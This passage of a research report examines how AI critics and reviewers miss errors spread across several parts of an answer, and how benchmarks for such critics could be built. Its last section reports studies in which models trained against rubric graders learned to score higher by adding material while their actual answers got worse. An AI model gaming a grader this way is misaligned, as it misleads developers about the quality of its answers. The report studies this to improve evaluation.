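Extraction is the main weakness of joint checking, because a solver can't test a commitment that isn't on the list. Metres don't appear in the garden formulas, for example, so a reviewer has to ask what would make each formula correct in order to list that assumption. When true statements mislead because of their order, the false claim is even harder to extract, since it appears nowhere in the answer.

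### Working out the result separately

VeriFin takes its formula from the question, the filing or a documented definition, and never from the answer it is checking. A reviewer who reruns the answer's own calculation will usually reproduce its mistakes.

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, looked at 190 wrong answers from AI agents that analyse company accounts. A model categorised the errors, and nobody checked its categories by hand. It attributed 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, 32 to a wrong definition, method or interpretation, and only two to errors in arithmetic, signs or accounting identities. In one case, a user asked how significant a division of Caterpillar was. The agent calculated the division's share of the whole company's revenue (19.1%) when it should have calculated its share of the reportable segments' combined revenue (17.5%). Repeating the calculation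 would not reveal the error, because the arithmetic was correct.

Working from the question can also reveal a wrong assumption used throughout an answer. Suppose the garden's lawn measures 30 feet by 20. The faulty formulas give an area of 600 square metres and a fence of 100 metres. A reviewer who starts from the measurements gets about 55.7 square metres and 30.5 metres. The answer's fence length is too large by a factor of 3.28, and its area by a factor of 10.76, which is 3.28 squared. There are 3.28 feet in a metre, so both discrepancies suggest that the answer treated feet as metres.

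For a program, the equivalent is to run it on cases whose correct results the reviewer has worked out from the task. This can expose a conflict between distant functions even if the reviewer has read neither, as with the program that saved dates in one format and read them in another.

When two results disagree, the reviewer still doesn't know which one is wrong or where the error is. Results can also agree because both rest on the same misunderstanding, which is a particular risk when the same model writes and reviews the answer. Many tasks also have no single correct result. Two good plans for an afternoon might have no stops in common, so the reviewer can't find errors by comparing stops, but can still compare properties that every good plan must have, such as a total time of five hours or less.

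### Starting from the request

To catch omissions, a reviewer can read the request first, list what a good answer would contain, and then look for each item.

Guan and colleagues built a version of FinVerify that checks long financial analyses. Models list the facts that the question requires, extract the claims from the agent's answer and match those claims to tables in the company's filings. Fixed rules then decide whether to accept the answer, reject it or abstain. An answer that leaves out a required claim fails, even if everything in it is correct.

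The test used 357 answers, including the 190 wrong ones. The published figures for FinVerify and for a model judge imply these results:

| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 120 of 190 | 155 of 167 | 12 |
| FinVerify | 21 of 190 | 69 of 167 | 65 |

FinVerify let through far fewer wrong answers, but it accepted less than half of the correct ones. It abstained on 67 answers, about half of which were correct.

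We can't tell how much of the improvement came from looking for missing claims, because Guan and colleagues did not report results for each check. Some of it may have come from the filing tables, which FinVerify could consult but the judge couldn't see. The team also designed its checks after studying the same 190 wrong answers, so results on new questions might be worse.

A reviewer who doesn't know that an answer needs something, such as the warning about the light switch, will probably leave it off the list of requirements. For common tasks, an expert could write the list once and reviewers could reuse it. The list also needs to be short, because almost any answer leaves out something that somebody would have liked.

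### Marking passages and scoring the whole

Translators have faced a similar problem, since a translation can read badly even if no single word is wrong. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) combines two older ways of judging translations. Annotators first mark each faulty passage as a minor or major error, then score the whole segment, typically a sentence or a paragraph, from 0 to 100. They can also report omissions with a "missing" tag.

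The older practice was to calculate the score from the marks:

score = −5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors.

This formula can count one mistake twice. In one example, a system translated "entered" with a German verb for typing something in. The annotator marked both the verb and its auxiliary, because correcting the verb also meant changing the auxiliary. The formula also penalises length, since a text with twice as many sentences and the same rate of errors gets a score twice as bad.

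Kocmi and colleagues tested 12 translation systems and one human translation from English into German, and compared annotators' judgements with separate ones by experts. For individual segments, the annotators' overall scores agreed with the experts slightly better than scores calculated from the annotators' error marks (correlations of 0.227 against 0.170 for one group of annotators, and 0.250 against 0.236 for another). All four correlations are low, so neither method is very reliable for a single segment.

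The team also replaced part of some translations with random words. Annotators gave the damaged version a lower overall score than the original in 86% of cases, but marked more errors in it in only 54%. In at least 32% of cases, the score fell although the number of marked errors did not rise. Part of this gap arises because two error counts are often equal, while two scores out of 100 rarely are. The damage was local, so the experiment shows only that an overall score can reflect a problem that the marks miss.

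Translation researchers have since adopted the method widely. Professional translators used it in the 2024 round of WMT, an annual comparison of translation systems, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025). *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) adapted a version of it for model reviewers.

In reviews of AI answers, the most useful signal may be a mismatch between the marks and the score. If a reviewer marks one trivial slip but gives the answer 40 out of 100, something else is probably bothering them, and the developer can ask what it is. The order of marking and scoring might also matter. Kocmi and colleagues want the marks to influence the score, but a reviewer who has found nothing to mark may then give a high score to an answer with a spread-out error. Asking for a provisional score first could reduce this risk, though nobody seems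 to have tested it.

### Using reviewers that read differently

Two reviewers catch more errors than one if they miss different ones. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether the second reviewer should be a different model. The test used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), all in Korean and apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors (56.7%), while two separate reviews by Opus found 64 (42.7%).

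The benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from variety. On the 29 pieces for which Song had complete results, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. A weaker model from another developer was no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

The data also have problems. Song is the only author, and the Opus reviews, including those in the main comparison, exist only as transcribed records that nobody can check against the model's original output. Song excluded one run of another condition, in which Opus reviewed its own work in the same conversation, because most of the run's findings also appeared in the script that had created the files. The Opus reviews in the main comparison also varied a lot, with three runs finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. The published comparison uses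 the first run, and other combinations of runs gave 45% to 57% for mixed pairs and 30% to 43% for pairs of Opus reviews.

A program matched findings to planted errors, mainly by comparing line numbers and keywords. A finding with the right line number counted as a match even if its explanation was wrong. The keywords were Korean, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the main run were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Opus found. That would exaggerate the advantage of the mixed pair.

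Changing the model did little for omissions. Averaged over all its reviews with the original request, GPT-5.4 found 53% of the planted contradictions, compared with 37% for Opus, but only 21% of the missing functions, compared with 19%. Showing a reviewer the original request didn't help much either. GPT-5.4 had almost the same F1 with and without it, and two weaker models scored slightly higher without it, although Song did not test whether those differences were significant. This isn't strong evidence against requirement-first review, because a model given the request may not list the requirements and check each one.

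Varying how the reviewers read may be more useful. One could list the requirements before seeing the answer, another could extract the answer's commitments and test them together, and a third could follow the instructions as a user would. In Dunsmore and colleagues' experiments, different reading techniques suited different defects, but nobody has shown that dividing the work this way finds more spread-out errors in AI answers than several identical reviews would.

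### A report with room for several places

A reviewer that finds a spread-out error also needs a way to report it. OpenAI's code-review format allows one range of lines for each finding. But in SARIF, a format for reports from code-analysis tools, one proposed change to a file can replace several separate passages, according to SchemaStore's *sarif 2.1.0*. *Add support for relatedLocations in SARIF format*, by the developer jamacku, describes a SARIF field that links a finding to other relevant places. GitHub can display these links, though jamacku calls the display "semi-usable".

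A format for reviewing AI answers could ask for five things in each finding:

1. The relation that fails, in a form that a reader can check, such as "the three visits must take no more than five hours in total".
2. Every place that a reader has to look at to see the failure. There may be several, or none if something is missing.
3. The possible repairs, each with all the places that it would change.
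4. Any outside facts or requirements that the finding depends on.
5. How confident the reviewer is, and what would change the verdict.

Kekatos and colleagues make a similar case for the fourth and fifth items. They complain that automatic fact-checkers rarely record which document settled a question or what would have reversed the verdict, so a confident mistake looks just like a correct answer.

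A review should list the places that reveal an error separately from the places that need to change. Otherwise, a user might correct one garden formula and leave the other four. The review should also include an overall score that doesn't depend on the number of findings, so that a reviewer can rate an answer as poor even without being able to explain why.

Naming the relation may also help a model correct its own answer. Hall and colleagues sent rejected answers back to the models that had written them. Qwen3-30B corrected 6.5% of its rejected answers about company filings when given a general request to try again. It corrected 46.3% on the first attempt when VeriFin identified the figures and formula that its answer conflicted with. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two groups of answers were different.

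### Reviewing a dinner plan

Suppose a user writes, "Plan a dinner for 12 people at 7 pm. I have £150 and one oven, and two of the guests are vegetarian." A model answers:

1. Roast two legs of lamb (£70) at 160 °C from 4 pm to 6:30 pm.
2. Roast potatoes (£20) at 220 °C from 5:45 pm to 6:45 pm.
3. Bake a lemon cake (£20) at 180 °C from 2 pm to 3 pm.
4. Buy drinks for £50.

All the prices, temperatures and cooking times are reasonable, so a reviewer who checks each statement separately will approve all four.

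The reviewer reads the request first and writes down five requirements: enough food for 12, ready by 7 pm, no more than £150, only one oven, and a main course for the vegetarians. The reviewer then lists the four costs, three periods in the oven and menu that the answer commits to, and checks them against the requirements.

The costs come to £160. The lamb and the potatoes need the oven at different temperatures between 5:45 pm and 6:30 pm. The cake also needs the oven, but it is finished before the lamb goes in. The menu has no main course without meat. The reviewer separately works out how much lamb ten people would eat and finds that two legs are enough.

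| What fails | Places that reveal it | Possible repairs |
|---|---|---|
| The total is £160 and the limit is £150 | Statements 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Save £10 on any of the four |
| The oven can't be at 160 °C and 220 °C at once | Statements 1 and 2 | Change the time or temperature in either |
| Two guests have no main course | None | Add a vegetarian dish |

These repairs affect one another. Spending £40 on drinks instead of £50 lowers the total to £150, but adding a £15 vegetarian tart raises it to £165, so the user has to save £25 in all. The tart may also need the oven, which is free between 3 pm and 4 pm. Suggesting the three repairs separately would give the user another plan that doesn't work, so the reviewer has to test the corrected plan as a whole.

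### The cost in false alarms

Every additional check can also lead a reviewer to object to good answers. This matters more when the errors are rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 answers contain a spread-out error, and a reviewer catches 80% of those but also objects to 10% of the others. It will make 40 correct objections and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its objections will be right.

The share of VeriFin's rejections that are right can vary widely with the model under review. On the 600 questions about company filings, it rejected 138 of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, and 92 of those rejections (67%) were right. GPT-5.5 gave only three wrong answers to the same questions. VeriFin rejected all three, but also 37 correct ones, so fewer than 8% of its rejections were right. The share fell because GPT-5.5 made far fewer errors. VeriFin was no stricter, and it rejected a smaller share of GPT-5.5's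 correct answers than of Haiku's. A reviewer that is useful today may therefore waste people's time once the model it reviews has improved.

Joint checks can also raise false alarms. Some of VeriFin's occurred because it had set up the wrong check, even though the solver's arithmetic was right. For instance, it compared a correct figure for 2025 with the accounts for 2026. A reviewer that lists commitments can similarly raise a false alarm by counting one cost twice or assuming the user must do both of two alternatives.

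Adding reviewers leads to more false objections if developers act on every finding. Two reviewers that each object to 10% of sound answers will together object to 19% of them if their mistakes are independent. Acting only on findings that both report would cut this to 1%, but would discard any error that only one reviewer found. In Song's main comparison, Opus and GPT-5.4 found 85 errors between them, but only 35 of these were found by both.

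It may be better to confirm each finding separately. This takes fairly little work when the finding states a relation, because a second reviewer only has to look at the places listed and repeat the sum or comparison. If confirmation removes four-fifths of the 95 false alarms in the earlier example and loses a tenth of the 40 correct ones, 36 correct alarms and 19 false ones remain, so about 65% are right. Confirmation works less well for omissions and misleading impressions, where there may be nothing to recalculate and the second reviewer has to make the same judgement as the first.

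## How can a test show whether a critic catches spread-out errors?

A developer can't tell from a single recall figure whether adding joint checks to a reviewer helps it catch more spread-out errors. If a test has 95 local errors and five spread-out ones, a critic that finds all the local errors and none of the spread-out ones has 95% recall.

Many published tests have this problem. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 papers on code review and concluded that the datasets reveal little about which reviewing abilities they measure.

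### How ordinary tests hide the weakness

Testers usually plant an error by changing one passage. For *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026), Tu, Ma and colleagues had models devise 10 to 20 errors for each of 220 conference papers on artificial intelligence, and a program inserted each error by replacing one stretch of text. Restoring the original words always repairs such an error, as it does with CriticGPT's one-line bugs, so tests built this way contain no errors that need changes in several places. In *FLAWS* (2025), however, a single planted error can consist of several excerpts from different sections.

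Scoring by location can also deny credit for a correct complaint. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in 74 scientific papers. A comment counted only if its quotation overlapped the altered text by at least 75% and a model judged that its explanation matched the error. Suppose a tester created the oven clash in the dinner plan by changing the time for the potatoes. A critic that quoted only the line about the lamb would get no credit, even if it explained the clash correctly. In a trial on mathematics papers, lowering the required overlap to 50% raised the number of errors found only from 25 to 27 out of 58. But a comment that quoted only the unaltered half of a conflict would fail at either threshold.

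A third problem is that testers often know of only one error per item. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) uses 83 real papers with confirmed errors, and 76 of them have only one recorded error. A reviewer who finds another genuine error gets no credit for it, and their precision score may also drop if the testers treat every unmatched complaint as a false alarm.

Some testers avoid that mistake by measuring only recall, but then they don't know how many complaints were wrong. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 without reasoning made 704 comments and caught 66 of the errors. With high reasoning effort, it made 512 comments and caught 71, the best result for any single system. Litvak did not assess whether the remaining comments were correct.

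Litvak's results also show why a breakdown by kind of error matters. Together, the systems caught 93 errors and missed seven. All seven were omissions, which a reader could not tell from the total alone. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged its absence.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planting errors lets testers know what a reviewer should find and vary one feature at a time. But the results depend on which model planted them. Tu and colleagues had five models look for errors planted by one another. On average, the models found 62% of the errors planted by GPT-5, but only 43% of those planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok-4. Some planted errors also turn out not to be errors. One member of Nguyen's team checked 40 of theirs by hand and found that 33 were valid, two weren't errors and five were unclear.

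Natural errors are more realistic than synthetic ones, but somebody must have noticed them first. The 91 errors in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* had led to 59 corrections and 32 retractions. Duplicated or manipulated figures account for 27 of the errors, even though the researchers had removed some to stop that type from dominating. *PRISMM-Bench* uses inconsistencies that peer reviewers flagged between the text, figures, tables and equations of real papers, on the grounds that synthetic errors don't capture real complexity. Neither collection can include errors that everyone overlooked, and spread-out errors may well be common among those.

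For *CRITICEVAL*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected real model answers at several levels of quality, including correct ones, and found that better answers were harder to critique. They scored textual critiques against reference critiques that GPT-4 had drafted and people had revised. If both GPT-4 and the human revisers missed a spread-out error, a critic that found it would be unlikely to get credit.

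A sensible test would use planted errors to measure how much spreading affects detection, then natural errors to check that the result carries over. It may not, since the system built by Teo and colleagues did much worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions.

### Tests that separate local from cross-section errors

Tu and colleagues labelled an error "cross-section" if a reader couldn't recognise it by inspecting one section alone. In the conference papers where they counted them, 22.7% of the planted errors were of this kind. They tried four ways of reviewing:

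- reading the whole paper in one pass
- reading it section by section, with a shared summary of the whole paper
- reading it section by section without the summary
- adding a plan and specialist agents to the version with the summary

Each cell below gives the percentage of all planted errors found, then the percentage of cross-section errors. The first figure includes the cross-section errors.

| Reviewer | One pass | Sections with summary | Sections without summary | Plan and specialists |
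|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1 / 53.6 | 48.4 / 56.5 | 45.8 / 46.4 | 57.3 / 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 / 50.0 | 60.7 / 58.3 | 55.4 / 51.4 | 70.3 / 64.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67.7 / 64.0 | 69.6 / 66.5 | 65.3 / 61.2 | 80.6 / 73.7 |

Cross-section errors were slightly harder than average for Gemini and GPT-5, but easier than average for Claude, which reviewed papers with errors planted by a different model. The summary clearly helped Claude with cross-section errors. Without it, Claude scored 10 points lower on them and under 3 points lower overall. For the other two models, the drop on cross-section errors was only one or two points larger than the overall drop.

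These figures don't rule out an effect of distance, because the errors also differed in other ways. Tu and colleagues found that exaggerated claims were harder to detect than explicit inconsistencies. A contradiction between two sections may be easier to recognise than an overstatement in one sentence, because the reviewer has to judge whether the overstated claim goes too far.

Nguyen and colleagues' results give reason not to assume that local errors are easy to find. Their best system, which used GPT-5.5, found 47.3% of small edits to equations, such as a changed sign or subscript. It found 83.3% of false claims and 85.2% of errors in experimental design or interpretation, which generally require more context. But when four cheaper models reviewed the full set of papers with the same system, they found about 56% of the small edits and 49% of the false claims. The number of small edits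 covered by the results varies between systems, so it is uncertain which kind of error is harder to find. A changed subscript also differs from a false claim in subject and length, not just in how much information a reader must connect.

Dycke and Gurevych made a more controlled comparison. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), they started from 133 accepted papers and made 391 edits that broke a critical link between claims and their support, and 540 that left the science sound. Testers can therefore check whether a reviewer reacts to the broken link or to any edit.

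*ProReviewer* (2026) reports results on 115 papers from that collection, each with one faulty finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews. Sometimes it had recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review. A test that scores only the finished review therefore can't show whether the system missed the error or noticed it but didn't report it.

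Other tests spread the evidence even further. The test in *Not Search, But Scan* (2026) includes errors in which one paper misreports another that it cites, so a reviewer has to read both to catch them.

### Building a better test item

To measure the effect of spreading, a test should change how many parts a reviewer must combine and keep everything else the same. Suppose a user lists six potted plants with their weights, and asks which to put on a shelf that holds 40 kg and which to leave on the floor. The answer always has six sentences, one for each plant. The tester makes three versions, with a suitable list of weights for each:

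| Sentences needed to see the fault | Weights of the pots on the shelf | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 kg | 42 kg |
| 2 | 20 kg and 22 kg | 42 kg |
| 4 | 9, 10, 11 and 12 kg | 42 kg |

All three answers overload the shelf by 2 kg, cover the same subject and are almost the same length. If a critic catches the error in the first but misses it in the third, the most likely reason is the number of sentences it has to combine.

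Each faulty answer also needs a correct counterpart. The tester can create one here by leaving the answer unchanged and having the user say that the shelf holds 45 kg. Because the two answers are identical, the critic can't do well by recognising a careless style or an awkward edit.

Annotators have to confirm that the four-pot version has no faulty sentence. This takes three steps, each preferably done by different people, so that nobody who knows the fault judges the parts.

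1. The first annotators see the request and one sentence, such as "Put the fern on the shelf." They decide whether any correct answer could include it. The fern weighs 12 kg, so it could go on the shelf with lighter plants or by itself.
2. The next annotators see the full answer with one of the four pots moved to the floor. Depending on which pot moves, the shelf holds 33, 32, 31 or 30 kg, and all of these are safe. Smaller groups weigh even less, so nobody needs to check them.
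3. The last annotators see the complete answer and write down what fails, namely that 9 + 10 + 11 + 12 = 42, which is more than 40. They also confirm that the twin is sound.

The shortcut in the second step works for weights but not for all prose, because removing a sentence can create a fault, for example if that sentence contained a necessary warning. Testers would then have to check the smaller groups too.

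Nguyen and colleagues used a model to screen their planted errors with a similar checklist. The model checked whether the altered passage was well formed when read alone, whether there was a concrete basis for judging it, whether it conflicted with that evidence, and whether it just looked like a typo. This is practical for screening thousands of edits. But passages that are plainly wrong by themselves, such as a description of a flawed method, can also pass the checklist, so a test of spread-out errors would still need the first step above.

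### Scoring the findings

A critic should get credit for naming the relation that fails, wherever it attaches the comment. "These four pots weigh 42 kg and the shelf holds 40" is correct whether the comment is on the sentence about the fern or on a sentence about one of the other three pots. "The fern is too heavy for the shelf" is wrong, even though the comment is on one of the right sentences.

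The plants test only whether a critic can recognise a spread-out error, since moving one pot always fixes the answer. A second series could vary the number of changes needed. For example, if the user gives weights in pounds, the answer might repeat the same numbers as kilograms in one, two or four sentences. A finding would get full credit only if it listed all those sentences or explained the mistake behind them.

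Testers should then report recall for each kind of error, next to the share of sound twins the critic objected to. If a critic objects to 60 of 100 four-pot answers and 55 of their twins, it can barely tell them apart. The groups need to be fairly large, because even with 100 items of one kind and a recall of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way.

False alarms can change which critic looks best. In *SciReview*, experts planted errors that looked plausible in their immediate context. GPT-5.4 found 62% of them on average, but its score fell to 10% when a single false alarm disqualified a run. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% under the same rule. Disqualification is harsh for a reviewer whose findings someone else will check, so it is more useful to publish the detection and false-alarm rates separately and let developers weigh them.

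*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measures both error detection and false alarms on clean papers. But it covers only objective errors that have a definite location, and each of its collections has just 15 papers.

### When a critic filters answers

Developers often use critics to decide which answers to keep, so a critic that catches local errors more reliably than spread-out ones changes the mix of errors that users see. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers have a local error and another five have a spread-out one. If a critic removes 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, two answers with local errors and four with spread-out errors remain. The share of faulty answers with spread-out errors rises from 20% (5 of 25) to 67% (4 of 6).

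In general, if there are L local errors and S spread-out ones, and the critic removes shares p and q of them, the spread-out share of the remaining faults is

S × (1 − q) / [S × (1 − q) + L × (1 − p)].

This share rises whenever the critic is better at removing local errors.

The calculation assumes that no answer has more than one error, that the critic removes no sound answers, and that nobody repairs or replaces the removed ones. Under those assumptions, the filter is still worthwhile, because it cuts the share of faulty answers from 25% to 7% (six of the remaining 81). But almost none of that improvement comes from spread-out errors, which affected 5% of the answers before filtering and affect 4.9% afterwards. If the critic also removed 10% of the sound answers, spread-out errors would affect 5.4% of the remaining answers.

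The critic's overall recall in this example is 19/25, or 76%, which doesn't reveal the problem. A developer who used the same critic to check the remaining answers would also miss most of the errors left in them.

### When a critic supplies the training signal

Training changes the answers a model writes, while filtering only selects among existing ones. If a grader checks for only some faults, a model that learns to satisfy it could produce more of the others. The best evidence comes from training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader checks one by one.

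In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. They distinguish graders that misapply the rubric from rubrics that leave something out.

GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, often misapplied the rubric. Three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited at the start of the medical training and 65% at the end. Across all the main training runs, 36% of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion with several parts. For example, a grader might accept an answer that gives a diagnosis but not the required reason for it.

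A better grader reduced these mistakes but didn't solve the second problem. When GPT-OSS-120B was the grader in medical training, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

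Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by rewarding inclusion. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. A model could therefore score higher by adding material. The additions can make an answer ramble without any one sentence being at fault, which is a spread-out error. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. All the judges were models, and the team ran each training set-up only once.

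*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical consultations. Training against a rubric raised coverage by five points but lowered appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. This happened in every run and with models of two sizes. The damage appeared only on criteria kept out of training. The measured loss was also smaller with a judge from the same family as the training grader than with an unrelated judge. Developers should therefore test a trained model with an unrelated grader.

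Adding an overall judgement to the training signal may help. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) observed that some aspects of quality fell as the total rubric score rose. They used overall preferences between answers to find aspects missing from the rubric, and reported that training on the completed rubric generally produced better answers.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that training against a partial grader can make answers worse in ways the grader doesn't check. They are weaker evidence about localised critiques, because the grader was a rubric rather than a critic that quotes lines, and some of the damage, such as false statements, was probably local. Nobody seems to have counted spread-out errors before and after training against a localised critic. The number per 100 answers would be a better measure than their share of all faults, because that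 share would rise even if training only removed local errors.
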